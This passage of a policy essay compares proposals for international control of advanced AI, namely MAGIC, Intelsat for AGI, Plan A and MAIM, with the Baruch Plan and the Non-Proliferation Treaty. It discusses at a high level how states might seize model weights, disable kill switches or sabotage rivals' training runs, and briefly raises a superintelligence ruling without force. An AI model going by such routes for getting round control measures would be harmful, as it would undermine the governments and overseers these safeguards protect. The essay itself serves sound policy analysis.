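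Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it had to know more than any potential cheat to recognise cheating. Baruch also argued that a monopoly makes inspection easier, because a dangerous plant run by anyone else is a violation and inspectors need not work out what it is for. This is probably the best argument for an authorised AI project too, since inspectors can find a large cluster much more easily than they can tell what its owner is training.

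Baruch thought a country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only about 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. Punishment therefore had to be fast. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

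The United States, which had the only atomic bombs, would keep them until the controls were working and the punishments were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
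| Existing bombs | Kept until controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the authority | Left with states |
| Violators | Punished internationally, with no veto | Punished under their own country's laws |
| Security Council veto | Removed for atomic violations | Kept |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's order of steps as a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources first, while the United States gave up little and could withdraw once it had the information. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power was American ignorance of its uranium and scientific progress, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because the Americans would have disarmed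 before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

### Why the talks failed

At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The vote helps explain why Moscow cared about the veto, because without one it could expect to lose most disputes over punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than Baruch supposed, since war was the only real sanction against a great power, with or without a vote.

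In March 1947, Gromyko was still demanding that the United States destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty. He accused Washington of trying to monopolise atomic energy, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The talks lasted until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

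Neither government seems to have wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet documents that show he approved a call for international inspection while the programme continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to make up for their shrinking army. The United States had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, and in 1949 the two countries together had more than 100.

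Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections open enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet defences, and no order of steps protected both sides equally. They think equal military strength would have made a fair bargain easier to find. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because China is much closer to the United States than the Soviet Union was in 1946. But they point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Staying behind in AI could therefore be a greater disadvantage than staying behind in nuclear weapons.

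Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. After the Baruch Plan failed, the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. But the plan is only one case, from the start of the Cold War, and it is better evidence about the problem of staging than about the chances of later plans.

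### A single laboratory for the world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) revived the idea for AI. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that MIRI proposed two years later. Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, and would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that did not comply.

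The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs whose behaviour researchers could understand and limit. It would move on to stronger systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), published the same month, pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, mainly because the researchers would not have to race if everyone else were stopped. The consortium is the sanctioned laboratory that Ball warned about, except that its supporters would make it answer to many governments.

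Hausenloy and his co-authors want broad participation in the moratorium but would limit who takes part in the most sensitive research. The first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, which members could share at almost no cost. Later, if general systems proved controllable, members would also share the money they made. Hausenloy and his co-authors accept that one laboratory may find safe methods more slowly than many competing groups would. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though a network would be harder to secure.

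They cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as evidence that secrets can be kept. The US military hid the project's purpose while about 130,000 people worked on it. But the example is weakened by Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the project who passed information to the Soviet Union. A similar leak from MAGIC could give a covert project methods that the rest of the world had agreed not to develop.

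Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and do not work out who would vote on the consortium's decisions or what would happen if a member tried to seize it. Miotti, a co-author, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Monopoly compared with the alternatives

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, weigh an International Monopoly against two other kinds of agreement between states. In one, a non-proliferation regime, a small group of great powers keeps the technology, agrees on norms for using it and gives everyone else some of the benefits. Great powers can accept this fairly easily because it preserves their lead and puts no inspectors in their laboratories. But it also lets them keep racing each other, so it works well only if the danger levels off as AI improves.

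Verified restrictions would bind the great powers too and cover more of the danger, but inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it. Emery‑Xu and his co-authors found no clear example of major powers accepting such restrictions on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

An International Monopoly would instead put some essential input, most likely the supply of advanced chips, under one international body. States would then have no large clusters, so nobody would have to supervise what they trained on them. Pooled resources might also put the project so far ahead that others stopped trying to catch up, which would leave less to police. The authors think this is more likely for AI than it was for nuclear technology, since AI development may favour the largest operator.

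They think it is too early to tell which option is most feasible. Their main worry about a monopoly is that the organisation could seize power, or that a group of states could capture it and shut the others out. But they suggest that an AI monopoly might lack the physical force to rule anyone, just as an international scientific agency would have no means of delivering a warhead. However, a superintelligence with the powers Forethought describes might not need physical force to rule.

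### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) sets out in much more detail how governments might share control. Its model is the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The paper recounts that the United States could have built the network alone, but instead founded Intelsat with a small group of allies in 1964. The interim terms favoured the United States but committed it to negotiating permanent ones later. The network reached every continent by 1969, and the United States lost its dominant position under the permanent terms of 1973.

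Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy a stake, but the companies would not get a vote. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept Chinese membership, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later.

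Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved the run and could check that the resulting AI would not be able to automate much AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and then superintelligence.

Forethought wants Intelsat for AGI to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought argues that a project with a decisive lead could pause for a few months at the most dangerous points, while a company with close rivals could not. Intelsat for AGI therefore depends on its managers actually pausing at those points after moving quickly at first, whereas MAGIC would go slowly from the beginning.

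The United States would hold a bare majority of the votes, but major decisions would need larger majorities. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The major decisions include when to deploy a model and what limits to place on its goals. One limit would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

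Forethought favours a coalition of democracies partly because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Suppose each of nine founding governments had a 10% chance of having a leader who did, and misusing the project required six of them to agree. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least six had such leaders would be about 1 in 16,000, compared with 1 in 10 for a project under one government. Real leaders influence and pressure each other, so the coalition's true probability would be higher. The calculation also leaves out the risk that one member takes the project by force, without the others' agreement.

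Forethought only tentatively considers the plan desirable. It hesitates mainly because nobody has governed a technology this way before, an international bureaucracy may make bad decisions, and the project would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

### What would stop the host from taking over

Forethought designed several safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can copy the model. If it is technically feasible, the project would therefore encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries named above. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders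 of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Dividing custody of the weights works best while nobody is using the model. To run the model in the ordinary way, a data centre has to combine the weights on its chips, and half of those chips would be on American soil, quite possibly run by an American company. A kill switch helps only if the allies notice a seizure before the host disconnects the switch or copies the weights. Once it had a copy, the host could run it on chips that had never belonged to the project.

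Spreading the sites around also protects less than it would have in 1946. A state that copied the weights would have the whole model, whereas seizing one of Baruch's plants would have gained it only that plant's output. The other members would not be helpless, since they would keep their own computing capacity and could run the model too if they could still decrypt it.

The allies' control over chip supplies gives them further leverage. Forethought concedes that this leverage could disappear if the United States built up its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI.

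A weaker host would be less able to keep what it seized. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Emery‑Xu and colleagues would put the infrastructure somewhere that any major power could destroy with conventional weapons, giving each of them a crude kill switch. They also mention requiring a key from each major power to start a training run. A vulnerable site would deter a takeover better than anything in the Intelsat plan, provided the strike came before the weights were moved elsewhere. It would also let any major power end the project for its own reasons. Forethought would put half of the capacity in the United States because it thinks this makes Washington more likely to join, so the United States, the most important member, may refuse a safer location.

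The interim terms are another weak point. Under the draft treaty, members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. European governments accepted a similar promise from Intelsat because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country that controlled AGI might find its lead growing, and would then have little reason to give up power just when its partners were least able to insist. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make such a deal if its dominance is increasing, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement once one member had a decisive advantage. The safeguards would probably make an early seizure difficult, but they offer much less protection against a host that already controls a superintelligence.

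### Why excluded states might accept it

Countries outside the project that stopped their own frontier training would receive a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. This offer is probably better than what most governments can otherwise expect, since they have no prospect of building AGI themselves and would have no claim on the profits of an American project. But the promises matter most after the project has succeeded, when countries outside it could not enforce them. Emery‑Xu and his co-authors expect developing countries in particular to hesitate before trusting richer ones with so much power.

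China has more to lose. It would have to halt its own frontier programme while the United States and its allies built what it had agreed not to build. Baruch at least promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, whereas Intelsat for AGI ends with the project owning a superintelligence. China could buy a stake that came with a vote, but it would have no kill switch and no part of the weights. Gromyko complained in 1947 that international management of atomic energy would end with countries splitting the profits according to how many shares they held, which is roughly what Intelsat for AGI offers.

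Forethought argues that the United States would gain from the plan because it could "entrench its dominance in AI", but that may give China a reason to object. China would have more reason to accept if it had a founding seat with a kill switch and part of the weights, though Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to this. It warns that without China, the project could lead to racing or conflict. It says other countries might respond to a purely American AGI project with cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war, and China could threaten any of these against a project run by the United States and eight of its allies.

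## The case for rivals checking each other without a central authority

The plans described so far all create a body that approves, inspects or builds advanced AI, and a government or faction that captured that body could misuse it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published in July 2026, presents a plan without such a body. In its year-by-year scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* calls this agreement Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. In an interview later that month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like it ranged from about 5% to 20%.

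### Plan A

Plan A is a partial AI ban that forbids companies from letting AI systems automate AI research at full speed but allows ordinary progress. In the scenario, governments halt new training for about six months in 2029 while they install monitoring equipment. AI then improves slowly until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, and governments hold it there until researchers can show that stronger AI would be safe.

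Slowing down is the first of four principles. The second is that companies publish nearly everything about how they train their best models, including running logs from the data centres that do the training. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep the weights to themselves so that terrorists cannot strip out a model's safeguards. Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to bring about the third, that several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. The fourth is that progress should be reversible. Rivals could disable or seize each other's newer data centres, so that if the deal collapsed nobody would restart the race with far more compute than before.

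Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would watch. Kokotajlo says the misconception that bothers him most is that the plan proposes a global regulator. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and grow within a year or two into a Consortium of every country with a large AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

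Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that starts work on a way for AI to keep learning on the job, a method that would also break many existing safety techniques. The work would show up in the logs, and the Chinese regulator might stop it. If it didn't, the US government could complain, threaten tariffs and, as a last resort, destroy China's newer compute, knowing that China would probably destroy America's in return. Kokotajlo wants that last step to carry such heavy losses that nobody would threaten it over a trade dispute.

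### Why a secret project would have little to gain

If every developer stops, any progress would put a covert project in the lead. Under Plan A, it would have to overtake companies that are still working and publishing what they learn. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the world's useful AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, which would leave a covert project with at most 1%. He argues that if it could reach superintelligence in two years with so little compute, the open projects could do it much sooner, probably in a few months. Governments that suspected a covert project could therefore let the open ones speed up to stay ahead.

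Publication also removes much of the advantage of secrecy. A cheating state could copy every published method, but so could everyone else, so its only lead would come from discoveries it made with its own few chips. This weakens the third premise of the monopoly argument, that other states' compliance makes cheating more valuable. It also weakens the fourth, because a state that got ahead would face rivals with capable AI of their own.

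Spreading capability protects least while the open projects are paused. During a three-year pause at the level of human experts, a covert team could start from the published frontier and go past it. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, three years of work on 1% of the chips would equal about 11 days of work by the open projects. But a good idea may need few chips, and a team with expert-level AI could have many researchers looking for one. Kokotajlo accepts that a small project could achieve a lot over decades. Spreading capability therefore makes a quick secret victory unlikely, but it gives less protection the longer the pause lasts.

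### Deterrence by sabotage

Plan A needs a signed agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain each other without one. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

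A rival has reason to attack an AI project because a developer that loses control of its AI endangers every country, and one that keeps control may be able to dominate the others. The rival would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, such as planting or extorting insiders to tamper with training data, or hacking a training run so that the finished model performs badly. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, missile strikes on data centres and threats against other targets. A government could try to protect its project by building it underground, but construction might take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

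Hendrycks and his co-authors reject both a voluntary moratorium and a national project to win a monopoly. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger a moratorium, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. An American superintelligence project would be visible from space, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Under MAIM, no state needs an enforcer's permission or can claim an exemption, because each relies on its own ability to damage rivals' projects.

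The threat of sabotage by rivals is a better defence against an openly authorised monopoly than against a covert project, because a state cannot sabotage a site it has not found. The argument therefore still depends on rivals noticing in time. They would also have to decide, perhaps from a few intercepted messages, that a training run was dangerous enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these risks, including inspections, AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules, and off-switches under joint control. These measures would bring back much of the machinery of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the stand-off to last for decades in any case.

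MAIM would also treat states unequally. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep large stocks of chips from terrorists and small pariah states, because deterrence works only on rational opponents. The powers that control the chips would presumably decide which governments count as rational. A country with no means of sabotage would have to hope that one of those powers shared its fears.

### A compute authority that states can switch off

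The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tries to give weaker countries a more direct role. It would create an international organisation to hold most of the world's frontier compute at a few remote sites and coordinate the development of safe AI there. This is close to the single laboratory that Hausenloy and his co-authors proposed, but with checks that the organisation would not control.

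The organisation could punish a member that broke the rules by cutting off its access to advanced models and, in the worst cases, to compute. Members could act against the organisation or each other through remote off-switches on the chips. A minority of members could trigger these. The proposal's illustrative figure is about 30%, or 12 members in a group of 40 countries. In an extreme case, a single state could attack the sites with missiles, which is one reason for putting them far from cities. A large enough minority could also impose a pause against the organisation's wishes.

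| | Who builds advanced AI | Who can stop it | What a small country has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Companies in several countries | Their own governments, or rivals that destroy newer data centres | Published research and a negotiated role in the Consortium |
| MAIM | Any developer that rival powers tolerate | States capable of sabotage | Very little |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | An international organisation at a few sites | The organisation, about 30% of members, or one strong state | A share in the off-switch and an allocation of compute |

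The low threshold is meant to stop powerful members from protecting a dangerous project by agreeing to ignore it. But it would also let a bloc of countries interrupt useful work to win concessions on something else. As with the kill switches in Forethought's plan, whoever seized the organisation might disable the off-switches first. Under Plan A, a faction would have to capture several companies in different countries to gain the same position.

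The proposal also has no easy way to get the leading powers to join. Under it, France, Britain and other willing countries would form an early coalition and announce in advance what kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene. That might increase the pressure to cooperate, but a coalition that tried to coerce the United States or China could also provoke the conflict it wanted to prevent.

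### What governments can measure and what they can agree

Plan A has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that it treats a common danger as if it were a bargain. Counting chips can show whether a state has kept a promise, but it does not give the state a reason to make one. The deal would give China American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to offer. If it preserved a decisive American lead instead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also reports Plan A's own estimate that the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant.

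Kokotajlo answers that the two governments can adjust the terms. The United States would give up its lead in methods, which he assumes Chinese spies are already eroding, but would lock in some of its lead in compute. He also points out that governments can change policy quickly, as the Trump administration did when it went from opposing AI regulation to using export controls to stop Anthropic from deploying Claude. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of steps, and now thinks the United States should regulate its companies first and then ask China to match it.

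Friedman would rather start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can withdraw. This seems easier to negotiate, and it would test whether the two sides can cooperate. But it could easily take longer than Kokotajlo thinks is available, since he sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Another critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Governments usually sign treaties to reduce what they might fight over, but Plan A would leave them bargaining and threatening while each held a growing part of the other's economy hostage. The authors replied that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that openness and mutual vulnerability would already improve on the present race. They may be right about the race, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to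 know how it could lose a dispute and keep its data centres.

Even perfect records would need someone to interpret them. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can show that a training run is about to produce something dangerous. If a million chips are missing from a register, an official has to decide whether a clerk made a mistake or a government is hiding a project. Kokotajlo calls bad decisions by regulators the authors' "number one concern".

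His remedy is to let many people see the evidence. Rival companies would have a motive to expose each other's mistakes, as opposing lawyers do, and the slower pace would give officials time to learn. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that academics and the public could examine evidence that now stays inside the laboratories. Wider scrutiny should catch more errors than a few auditors who visit once a month and might be corrupt or easily misled. A president could still ignore the experts who turned out to be right.

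In the interview, Kokotajlo described how this could go wrong. A new American president favours faster progress, and some companies have a plausible argument that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies to stop the United States, so it goes ahead. Everyone can see what it is doing, but nobody is willing to punish it, so in practice it is exempt.

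Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability q that the American project will end in domination or disaster, with harm H, and that destroying both sides' newer compute would cost it C. Destroying the compute is worthwhile only if

qH > C.

If C is a tenth of H, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 10%. Kokotajlo expects the cost to rise as economies come to depend on AI, so unless the harm rises as quickly, the threat will deter less each year. He replies that other governments would hold back only if they thought the outcome would probably be acceptable to them, and that they would at least have had several years to study the danger. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests banning new data centres but letting methods improve, so that a collapse would not release a large stock of compute. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but says that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

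### Who is protected when only two states are checking

Rivals check each other only while they want different things. One critic argues that for every plan that spreads power, there is a slightly different plan that leaves power with the governments in charge, and that those governments will prefer it. For instance, they might keep the inspections but drop the protections for customers' privacy. Kokotajlo replied that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. He told 80,000 Hours that openness would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

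The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games. In rough outline, one of them had the US president become a dictator and divide the world with Xi Jinping, although Europe and many Americans tried to stop it. In three or four others, countries shut down most data centres and formed a consortium, while the United States, China or both ran small covert projects on smuggled chips. These games are weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are, because the players were improvising and many games began with AI already close to automating its own research. But they show that people asked to act realistically as the leaders of the enforcing states sometimes choose to cheat.

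Publishing research makes it harder for two governments to hide a private bargain. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader proposed restricting advanced research to vetted scientists and placing Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader pointed out that if the scientists found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and could each use it in secret. With publication, everyone else would learn of the method, but anyone with enough chips could also use it, which the first reader thought would be worse.

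Two states that check each other mainly protect themselves from each other. A third country benefits if it also wants to prevent an American or a Chinese monopoly, but it has much less protection if the two agree to build superintelligence together or to keep everyone else from catching up. The people living under the two governments are also poorly protected, because neither government has much reason to risk its data centres over how the other treats its own citizens.

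Rivals could check each other better if more states with real leverage were involved. Friedman complains that Plan A treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as side issues, even though each has its own interests and some control over the chip supply. They could refuse to supply a joint American and Chinese project, but the two powers might already have enough chips. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would in theory protect such countries better, because a minority of members could switch the project off, but the United States and China would first have to agree to put their chips where that minority could do so.

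## The nuclear treaty that exempted five states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best evidence that governments will exempt themselves from a ban they enforce on others. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it and submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Five may keep nuclear weapons, and the other 186 have promised not to acquire any.

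### Two sets of duties

The treaty exempts five states by dividing its parties into two classes and forbidding only one class to make nuclear weapons. No article gives any state a right to them. The main duties below are from *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
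| I and II | May not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to get them | May not receive, make or otherwise acquire them |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | Same duty |
| VIII | Each can block any amendment | Can block one only while on the board of the inspecting agency |
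| IX(3) | Exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Did not |

Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested a nuclear device before the cutoff date in Article IX(3) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cutoff fell 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify. India first tested in 1974, so it could join today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its weapons.

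In return, the other countries got Article VI and help with nuclear power. Article VI has no deadline, and the treaty appoints no one to judge whether disarmament negotiations are in good faith. The drafters did set deadlines in Article III, which gave the first non-nuclear members 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements and 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring them into force.

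Removing the exemption would require the consent of the five nuclear-weapon states that benefit from it. A majority of all the parties, including all five, must approve an amendment, and it cannot take effect until all five have ratified it, so any one of them can block it at either stage.

### Who holds the bomb and who holds the veto

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that the same five countries are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's drafters exempted the countries that already had the bomb, whether or not those countries were going to help enforce the rules, so the overlap is not a clear case of enforcers exempting themselves. Governments signed the UN Charter, which created the permanent seats, three weeks before the first atomic test in 1945. In 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's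 seat, while the government in Beijing had the bomb. France and the People's Republic of China did not join the treaty until 1992.

The five states' seats on the Security Council made their exemption more secure. The treaty contains no penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, and if a country breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. Any of the five can then veto action against itself or a friendly state, a power Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. The five have used their influence mostly on behalf of friendly states, because they have few obligations of their own that an inspector could catch them breaking.

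### Inspection by invitation

The IAEA calls its inspections and accounting checks "safeguards". By June 2025 only three of the treaty's non-nuclear members lacked a full safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA (2025). The five nuclear states have instead made voluntary offers. Each government lists civilian sites that the agency may inspect, the agency chooses a few of them, and the government can later withdraw material from safeguards. President Lyndon Johnson made the American offer in December 1967, largely because West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones. The offers made commercial competition fairer but did not restrain the weapons programmes.

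The IAEA concluded that in 2024 the material it had safeguarded at "selected facilities" in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow (Nuclear Engineering International, *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). That finding could be true every year while a government built as many warheads as it liked elsewhere. An AI ban could have the same gap if inspectors visited commercial data centres in the United States and China but not military ones. Even with accurate inspection reports, nobody outside the two governments would know whether the ban was working.

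The treaty bars non-nuclear states from having nuclear explosives but not from every military use of nuclear energy, and Article III safeguards cover only material in peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement therefore lets a country take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. The country must tell the agency and promise not to use the uranium in a weapon, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. This leaves a gap, because some naval reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a bomb and no navy wants inspectors examining its submarines. Brazil and Australia, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, have negotiated with the agency over how to apply the clause.

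Armed forces would probably ask for a similar exemption from an AI ban, and the draft treaty already comes close to granting one by allowing lighter checks at sensitive sites.

### What the world got for the exemption

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. No country that joined as a non-nuclear state and stayed in is known to have a nuclear weapon. Chatham House sharply criticizes the treaty's recent failures but still calls its record on preventing the spread of weapons impressive by historical standards.

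The treaty is probably only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. This suggests that enforcers can be effective without obeying their own rules. Every new nuclear power makes an existing arsenal less useful, so an exempt state has a strong selfish reason to enforce the rule against others. It also has reasons to make exceptions for its friends, and the United States never put the same pressure on Israel.

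India objects that the treaty made a temporary inequality permanent. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law. The IAEA's list of votes shows that India abstained, as did Brazil and France, although France was about to gain an exemption. After India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "Against Nuclear Apartheid" that a few powers could not call nuclear weapons essential to their own security and deny the same reasoning to everyone else. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, although it had stayed outside the treaty and built the bomb.

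The treaty once gave the other members a way to end the inequality. After 25 years, a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The other members got promises of disarmament and a stronger review process in exchange, but gave up their only scheduled chance to refuse. Refusing would have given them little leverage anyway, because if the treaty had ended, the five would have kept their arsenals and the others would have lost the assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs.

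Non-nuclear states then turned to the International Court of Justice. In July 1996, at the General Assembly's request, the court gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Its judges agreed unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. That is a stronger duty than a plain reading of Article VI suggests, but advisory opinions are not binding. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear powers. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in such cases. The court dismissed all three cases in 2016 because it found no legal dispute between the parties. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

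Countries that reject the exemption have written a separate treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons for every party. In 2017, 122 countries adopted it, and it has been in force since 2021. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined, so it doesn't cover any existing warheads. Its members held their first review conference in New York in the week to 4 December 2026. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they adopted a declaration by consensus and agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear testing, but put off setting up a fund to pay for it.

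Singh was right that the inequality had become permanent, at least for as long as the five want it. It is harder to show that a better bargain was available. The five would not have given up their weapons in 1968, as the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests, and an equal treaty without them would have left its members depending on the goodwill of countries that could destroy them. Most governments seem to have preferred an unfair treaty that kept their neighbours from getting the bomb. They might have won more in return for signing, though, such as a timetable for disarmament or inspections of the five.

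### Nuclear disarmament in 2026

There were about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026, almost 86% of them held by the United States and Russia. Defenders of the treaty can fairly point to this large reduction, but the total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads. Stockpiles available for use grew by about 130 warheads in a year. China's arsenal grew from around 600 to 620, Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 to 260, and all nine nuclear powers are modernising their forces.

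The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Chatham House notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while the two governments negotiated, but Trump turned him down. Outsiders have also lost the official figures that the two sides declared under the treaty. Kristensen and Korda, who relied partly on those figures, now have to estimate.

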